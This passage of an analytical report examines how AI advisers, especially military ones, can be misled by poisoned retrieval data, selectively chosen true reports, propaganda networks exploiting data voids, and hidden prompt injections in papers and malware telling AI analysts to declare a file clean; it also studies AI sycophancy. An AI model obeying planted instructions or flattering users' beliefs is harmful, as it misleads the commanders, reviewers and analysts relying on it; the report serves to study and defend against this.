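An early experiment suggested that both were feasible. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents, and the models gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. This is direct evidence that a small amount of material in a large store can reach the model and determine its answer. However, the researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote the texts for them, whereas an enemy would have to guess what an officer was going to ask. The questions were also factual, with no opinion attached, so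 the experiment did not test sycophancy.

Once a model retrieves a planted document, the document's effect depends on what else the model reads. In the health-question experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, a single harmful document did great damage on its own, but GPT-4.1 almost always answered correctly when eight of ten passages were helpful. A planted report may therefore have a large effect on a subject with few other sources and almost none on a subject with many. Intelligence staffs often work on subjects with few sources because the enemy is trying to keep them uninformed.

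An AI system can interpret its inputs accurately and still be corrupted if the inputs are bad, according to the essay on Schneier on Security. The harmful health documents and a forged report from the northern bank could both mislead a model this way. Neither needs to contain an instruction, so software that looks for hidden commands could examine them and find none.

### True reports that mislead

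True reports can also mislead. In 1973, accurate reports of Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal helped to mislead Israel.

A simple calculation shows how much selection can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 true and independent reports bear on the river crossing. Ten are each 1.5 times as likely if the attack is coming in the north, and the other ten are each 1.5 times as likely if it is coming in the south. Taken together they cancel out and should leave the staff's odds where they were:

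1.5¹⁰ ÷ 1.5¹⁰ = 1

If only the ten northern reports reach the AI adviser, and it treats them as a fair sample, it will multiply the odds of a northern attack by about 58. Every report it cites will be accurate, so an officer who checks them one by one will find no errors.

The error is ignoring how the reports reached the staff. If the enemy would have let the staff see the same ten reports whichever crossing it had chosen, the reports are equally likely under both plans, and their combined likelihood ratio is 1. To work this out, the adviser would need to know what the enemy was willing to show and what it was hiding, and the reports seldom contain that information.

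Security filters are little help here. The ones Anthropic describes check incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and an accurate report of an exercise contains no such text. The competitions and system cards don't measure this danger, because they count how often a model takes harmful actions or follows injected instructions. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still give a confident, well-sourced but wrong answer about the river.

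The wording of the officer's question also affects which reports the system retrieves, so the enemy may not have to do all of the selecting. The officer's own belief can therefore make the evidence more one-sided before the model's agreeableness has any effect.

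## How much an adviser's agreement should and does persuade people

Suppose the AI adviser at the river has read the planted reports and told the commander that she is right. Whether this helps the enemy depends on how much she relies on the answer. How much she should rely on it depends on how often the adviser would agree with her if she were wrong.

### What agreement is worth

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose she is 70% sure that the attack will come in the north. The adviser agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so

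odds after agreement = (0.7 / 0.3) × 1.5 = 3.5

which is a probability of about 78%. If she wrongly assumes that the adviser agrees only 20% of the time when she is wrong, she will use a ratio of 4.5 and end up about 91% sure. The extra 13 points come entirely from misjudging the adviser.

| Adviser agrees when she is right | Adviser agrees when she is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Her confidence after agreement | Her confidence after disagreement |
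|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 91% | 23% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 70% | 70% |

The bottom row applies if the enemy can make the adviser agree whichever crossing the enemy has chosen. The adviser's answer then gives her no evidence about the crossing, so her confidence should stay at 70%, but she can't easily tell that this is the case. Sycophancy also leaves the enemy less to do. If an impartial adviser would endorse her mistakes 20% of the time and a sycophantic one 60%, the enemy has to add only 30 points to the sycophantic adviser's rate to reach 90%.

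A sycophantic adviser's disagreement should change a commander's confidence more than its agreement does. In the middle row, agreement should raise her confidence by eight points and disagreement should lower it by 33. She can expect agreement 81% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6), so the frequent small gains and occasional large losses cancel out, and her average confidence stays at 70%. A commander who comes away from nearly every consultation much more confident is therefore probably giving the adviser's agreement too much weight.

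She might ask a second AI system. If its errors were independent of the first system's, a second agreement would raise her confidence to 84%. But two systems that read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that, once the first has agreed, the second also agrees 98% of the time when she is right and 95% of the time when she is wrong. The second agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, and raises her confidence by half a percentage point. If the second system disagreed, which would be rare, her confidence should fall to 58%. Agreement from a human analyst who has read only the first system's summary would be similarly weak evidence.

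### Evidence chosen to fit the belief

An adviser can also confirm a belief by choosing which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths built a mathematical model of this. A person forms a hypothesis from some initial data (d₀), tells a chatbot about it, and receives a new piece of data (d₁). An impartial chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and draw the new data from the world as it is. A sycophantic one generates data that would be expected if the hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and updates in the ordinary way, for every possible hypothesis h:

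p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

There is nothing wrong with this reasoning except that the evidence is circular. Averaged over the hypotheses people might start with and the data they would then receive, their beliefs don't move at all:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A large group of such people would get no closer to the truth however long they talked to the chatbot, but each would grow more confident in their initial guess. This would happen even without confirmation bias, as long as they wrongly assumed that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to what they thought.

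Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess is "increases by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess but can't show which of the two is right. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

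| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions produced much the same results as the one told to confirm people's guesses. With a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% of people found the rule. People shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it did not find the rule at statistically significantly different rates, so the comparison with random sequences is the stronger evidence.

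People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had the right answer. The published averages imply that, among people whose guesses the chatbot contradicted, those who found the rule ended roughly 50 points less confident than they started. They had apparently been much surer of their first guess than of the right answer. Staff who judged an AI adviser by how confident they felt after using it could easily prefer the worse one.

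The puzzle was abstract, little was at stake, and the typical participant finished the study in under six minutes. Dropout was also uneven, with final confidence ratings missing for 16.1% of participants who saw random sequences and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. These missing ratings are too few to explain a gap of more than 60 points in confidence.

The confirming sequences in this experiment were all genuine examples of the rule, and nobody planted them. The participants' own guesses determined which examples they saw. People do something similar with search engines, according to earlier research that Batista and Griffiths cite. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful will search for "health risks" instead of "health effects" and won't notice that the wording has skewed the results.

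### Being told that one is right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a more personal kind of agreement. They gave eleven models 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described things they had done or were considering. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, have since been replaced by newer ones. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

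This limits how much such a model's approval should persuade people. Even if the average model sided with every author who was in the right, the likelihood ratio of its approval could not exceed 1 / 0.51, or about 2. That would justify raising confidence in a belief from 70% to at most 82%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the forum disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger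 in the imagined disputes, where approval raised people's sense of being right by 1.5 to 2 points.

These comparisons are between approval and disapproval, so they don't show how much of the effect came from approval alone. The commander's confidence should be 41 points higher after agreement than after disagreement, but agreement accounts for only eight of those points. Similarly, in the number puzzle, confirming sequences raised confidence by 9.5 points and contradictory ones lowered it by 20.6. Much of what Cheng and colleagues measured could be people sensibly accepting criticism. They had considered using a neutral reply for comparison but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A staff might likewise take an assessment as agreement merely because it contains no objection.

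Participants trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. A similar mistake took the commander from 78% to 91% when she overestimated how independent her adviser was.

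Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed human adviser as more trustworthy, but the replies influenced both groups equally. Labelling an assessment as AI-written might therefore make officers say they trust it less without making them less likely to believe it.

A quarrel with a friend is very different from a river crossing. People want to think themselves decent, but they may have no such personal interest in a judgement about enemy divisions. A commander who has staked her reputation on an assessment, however, could have some of the same motives.

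### When the machine contradicts the user

Most research on automation bias measures how often people give way when a machine disagrees with them, rather than how its agreement affects them. Giving way is not always a mistake. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the aircraft's computer handles the launch more reliably.

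*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment to test the general public on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

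People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with moderate knowledge and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they have learned its limits. These differences are real but small, and the statistical models used to estimate them explain very little of the variation between answers.

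Participants could also change an answer without being biased. They got an average of 2.65 right in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The figures for switching combine good advice with bad, so they measure reliance on advice in general. People relied on human advice too, and they followed a human slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was supposedly well tested.

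#### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They focused on the easier trials, where participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

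The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference to them. This is encouraging, but the researchers could not show that West Point's training caused the difference between the groups. The cadets were volunteers, and they answered in 2025, while the civilians had answered in 2022.

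They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than overreliance. The trial counts cast doubt on this. Each cadet had five easier trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice, so the cadets should have had about 520 easier trials with AI advice. The published percentages are based on 516. They therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed would count as having rejected its advice. If so, the 45% figure is a poor measure of distrust.

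In the river case, the commander is wrong and the AI agrees with her, so she has no answer to change. An experiment that measures automation bias by counting changed answers therefore cannot detect the harm from the AI's agreement.

Stronger evidence of distrust comes from Israel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of the researchers describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The full study, *Black Box Warfare*, covered two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with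 clear limitations, but it is much larger than the West Point study and its task was closer to a soldier's job.

When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detail about the intelligence, the gap between human and AI disappeared. In their abstract, they present this as a benefit of AI that can explain itself, and say that it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But explanations could also be a weakness when an enemy is planting false reports. An adviser that explained why it expected a northern attack would list the reports pointing to one, including the planted ones, and this could persuade an officer who had been rightly sceptical of the conclusion alone.

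Distrust is only a partial defence. A commander who ignores her AI adviser will avoid the unjustified rise in confidence from 70% to 91%, but she will still be 70% sure of something false. She will also miss the adviser's rare disagreements, from which she has most to learn. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

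#### Effort and experience

People may check an AI's answer less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. At the river, challenging the adviser's answer means going back through a week of reports.

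Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. They call this "cognitive surrender". The same article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

Automation can change how a team works as well as what each member thinks. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist, describes NASA experiments with flight crews. Some crews had electronic checklists with automated prompts, and others had paper ones. When the prompts were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to one another less before deciding. A staff that discusses its assessments less will have fewer chances to hear from the one officer who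 thinks the attack is coming in the south. Hay adds that nobody yet knows how much automation bias will affect army units under the stress of combat.

The results from West Point and the nine-country survey suggest that knowledge of AI improves checking, but experience in a field doesn't always help. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the false prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

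The agents' denials are a reason to be careful with surveys that ask officers about their trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to react to hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, varying the systems' features to see which ones affected trust. Their answers help explain what officers want from an adviser, but don't show how the same officers would treat its advice in a real operation.

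### Staffs in wargames

Wargames are closer to how a staff uses AI, because people work in a group to produce a plan under time pressure. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o in at least the larger exercise.

In that game, set in the Pacific, the organisers discouraged a team of staff officers from using the AI at first. As soon as they were allowed to, the officers asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources, which the officers needed 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of this episode.

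The AI had proposed the bad idea itself, so people were deferring to the machine rather than the reverse. The other exercise is more relevant to sycophancy. Army strategists on a training course drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the AI's omission to the way such models work, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned the island. Whatever the cause, the AI didn't correct the group's oversight, and the students might have taken its silence as a sign that they had covered everything.

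Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no comparable teams working without AI, so we can't tell whether such teams would have spotted the resource problem sooner or thought of Taiwan. A human planner can also produce a bad first draft, and colleagues may be slow to criticise it. The exercises show that trained officers can defer to a flawed AI plan, but they don't measure how often this happens.

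### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies combines trained analysts, an agreeable AI and an active deceiver, and there may be no public study that does. The sycophancy experiments used members of the public and had no deceiver. The Israeli and West Point experiments used military participants, but the AI did not adapt its advice to their beliefs. Much of the discussion about intelligence analysts' use of AI consists of warnings. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, cautions that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

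*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closest to testing a deceptive adviser. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

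That last comparison is a rare direct test of whether an AI misleads people more than a human would, and the AI did. But the chatbot was working for the seller, whereas the adviser at the river belongs to the staff, and the enemy can influence it only through what it reads. The investors were also choosing between unfamiliar funds, so they had no long-held belief for the chatbot to confirm.

Simply combining the separate results can't fill the gap, because soldiers who resist a machine that contradicts them may be as ready as anyone else to believe one that agrees with them.

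## Recorded attempts to influence civilian AI systems through their inputs

In the prompt-injection contests and the poisoning experiments, researchers made sure the attacker's text reached the model. Outside the laboratory, people have had to get their material into AI systems' inputs themselves, and some have succeeded. The best-studied example is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of pro-Russian websites.

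### The Pravda network

The network began publishing in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and produce no original reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

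Hardly anyone reads the Moscow-based network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network was aimed at AI models instead of human readers. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

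Dougan's remark shows that a propagandist had thought of influencing AI, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the Pravda sites. Automated republishing is also cheap enough to continue without readers, so a lack of readers wouldn't prove that the sites were aimed at AI. The evidence about who runs the network is therefore stronger than the evidence that its operators meant to influence AI.

To measure the effect, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots 45 questions each about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers and debunked it in 48.22%. In the rest, they declined to answer or said they didn't know enough. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's articles, so most of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim contained no such link. Part of the reason is that two of the chatbots never cite sources. The chatbots could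 also have found the claims elsewhere, since the network copies them from other sources.

A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim, though about a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of a factual disagreement.

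Counting links to Pravda sites can miss some of the network's influence. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites directly in March 2025 and instead cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Nearly all the answers with Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found in April came from Copilot, so it can't have stopped completely. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have also used Pravda sites as sources, so a chatbot could pick up the network's claims from Wikipedia.

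### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious question from a supposed user who was trying to produce misinformation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot repeats false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malicious ones. Its overall rate would be 33% in an audit with equal numbers of each type, but 10% in an audit with only neutral questions.

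One of NewsGuard's leading questions asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. He hadn't, and the app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Accepting a claim and citing a site are different measures, so the two results are not directly comparable. The scoring also differed, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution attached.

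The subject of a question matters as much as its wording. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. They also asked five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and the 160 answers contained 20 citations of Pravda. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, where a chatbot's search finds little except disinformation.

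Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate manipulation, but the two are compatible. A void makes it easier for a false claim to reach the chatbot, but somebody still has to publish it. Lawfare describes the Pravda campaign as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems and also warns about data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. This is a reasonable argument about what Pravda's operators intend, but voids remain a risk whatever their intent.

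A journalist's experiment shows how little effort it can take to get chatbots to repeat a false claim. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. The journalist had made it up, so there is little doubt that they got it from his page. Despite the post's title, the short delay suggests that the chatbots found the page through retrieval rather than training.

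### Follow-ups in 2026

The largest audit supports the lower estimates. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions.

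Carl Miller and colleagues at the British think tank Demos questioned five AI models in three languages about 50 claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers treated the claims as credible or as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a retired model that only developers could use.

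Miller also thinks the group's operators set up its sites for AI systems to read, partly because 98% of the pages his team checked let AI companies' software copy their text without limit (Miller 2026, *AI Manipulation*). That is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary publishers who want people to find their work may do the same. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post from flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories but disputes that Russia rigged the sites for AI.

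In October, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reported much worse results. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media didn't. Both models repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers. The table compares the audits.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
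|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious, on 15 false claims | Repeating the claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, ten of them narrow | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Treating the claim as credible or debatable | 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news reports | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
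| GDI | Only subjects without mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

GDI's figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, which is close to something a military staff might ask. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, while at least one said there was no evidence for it, so an officer who asked only once would not know that asking again could produce a different answer.

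GDI's results are more relevant to the staff at the river than an average over thousands of questions about well-covered news, because an enemy's next move is close to a data void. Unlike a public chatbot, the staff has its own sensors and agents, whose reports can fill some of the void.

Repeated audits show no steady improvement. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for January 2026. These audits covered false claims from all sources, and the claims tested changed with the news, so differences in the questions may explain some of the change in the rate.

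Propaganda can also influence a model through its training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that governments' control of the media already does this. In one comparison, models answered more positively about China's government in Chinese than in English. A state that controls most of what people publish in a language contributes far more training data than a few planted pages would, and may do so without intending to influence AI.

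#### Leading questions and search engines

Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested whether a user's apparent opinion affects which sources a chatbot cites. For *Talking points* (2025), he asked four chatbots questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones, a pattern he calls confirmation bias.

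But the questions differed in more than the opinion behind them. One neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, while the malicious version asked for examples of men forced into the army. Even an impartial chatbot would consult different sources for those two questions. With about 100 answers of each type, the difference between neutral and biased questions could also be due to chance.

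None of these audits shows whether people would do better without AI, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 neutral and leading questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than the search engines to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged. A search engine counted as doing so if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links.

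In this test, a chatbot was safer than an ordinary web search. However, NPR compared only what the tools displayed, not how people interpreted it. A careful reader might distrust a page of links from unfamiliar sites but accept the same claim in a chatbot's summary.

### Hidden notes to AI reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden notes in their papers for any AI that might review them, a technique known as prompt injection. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Some notes demanded a good review, and others gave detailed instructions for the evaluation. The intent is much clearer than in the Pravda case because the researchers wrote down what they wanted.

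One author who had planted a note told the Blog of the APA (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025) that the note had to be secret because a reviewer who noticed it could easily work around it. Organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, called such notes misconduct even though they had forbidden reviewers to use AI. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they compared planting a note to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one.

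Lin's search can't show whether any of the 18 notes led to a better review. He found none in published papers, but authors could have removed them after review.

The organisers of ICML 2026 provided better evidence that hidden text works when they put it in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Nihar Shah, who led the effort, says it identified hundreds of these reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules.

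The hidden text must have changed the AI-written reviews in a way the organisers could recognise, but the reviewers submitted them without catching the change, even though they were experts with a strong reason to avoid detection. However, the organisers only needed to leave a trace, while an author who wants a favourable verdict needs the AI to misjudge the paper. These figures also don't give a success rate, because the number of reviewers who used AI without getting caught is unknown.

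### Malicious software that addresses AI analysts

Security teams increasingly use AI to examine suspicious files. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes instructions in the program for any AI reading the code to abandon its task and report that the file was clean.

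The attempt failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point Research tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis of the program. The program looked like an unfinished component or an experiment, and the researchers could only guess whether its author had a practical purpose or was just curious. They expected more and better attempts. Two models' resistance to one clumsy note is weak evidence of how a defender's AI would handle those.

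A successful attempt of this kind would resemble the case at the river, because a false all-clear looks the same as a true one. Most files a security team checks are harmless, so the team would expect an all-clear and have little reason to look again.

### What the records miss

Incident reports can prove that someone tried to influence an AI system, and often that their text reached it. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. In a hypothetical case where 20 of 100 attempts succeed, and defenders notice 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they would record 64 failures and two successes. The apparent success rate would be 3%, when the true rate is 20%.

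This bias is the opposite of the one in the historical cases, where failed deceptions were more likely to go unrecorded. An army that walks into an ambush knows it was misled, and the victors usually tell the story later. Someone who acts on a corrupted summary may never find out that it was corrupted. In the two clearest successes here, the hot-dog ranking and the ICML reviews, the people who planted the text announced the result themselves, which a hostile intelligence service would not do.

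The audits avoid some of this problem by testing chatbots directly, but researchers wrote the questions. Google told NPR that questions like theirs are "rare" in normal use. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would show how often users ask about a data void or word a question to fit what they already think. Those data still wouldn't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers would have to measure users' beliefs before and after they asked, which none of these audits did.

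## What armed forces have written, rehearsed and experienced

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a public chatbot, but not to a classified military one. Outsiders therefore learn about the deception of military AI from written warnings, exercises and, since February 2026, a war in which American commanders relied heavily on AI. Nearly everything published about military sycophancy is a warning, which is the weakest evidence of the three because it shows only that somebody has thought of a danger. An exercise can show that a trick works on friendly forces playing the enemy, and a war can show that it works on an enemy who is trying not to be fooled.

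### Warnings about AI that agrees

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, wrote an early paper on the subject, *Digital Yes-Men* (2025). He expects sycophancy to worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and to lead the whole army to trust its AI too much in the long term. He presents both effects as theory, not as observations from a headquarters.

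The Asser Institute's summary of *Digital yes-men* (2025) gives an example in which an AI system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians. The correct but unwelcome answer is that a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Nobody has fed the system false information, so an army could make this mistake with no enemy involved.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), called sycophancy a "severe threat". Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper warned agreeable systems could enclose commanders in "information cocoons" and justify choices they had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It expected more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage. Liu's summary attributes these harms to the army's own commanders and machines,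 not to an enemy misleading them.

The warning came from a military that wants more AI. Two months earlier, *PLA Daily* had urged the Chinese armed forces to adopt AI faster and called the Iran war the first in which AI was used across the whole cycle of operations, according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The warning may reflect something Chinese officers have seen, or only the civilian research on chatbots.

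### Warnings about AI that an enemy deceives

Military writers were worrying about enemies who deceive machines well before chatbots became common. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) begins with a story in which an enemy fools an American tank brigade's computer vision system into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the crews shoot at their own side two miles away. The story is based on a real event in which tank crews made much the same mistake without AI.

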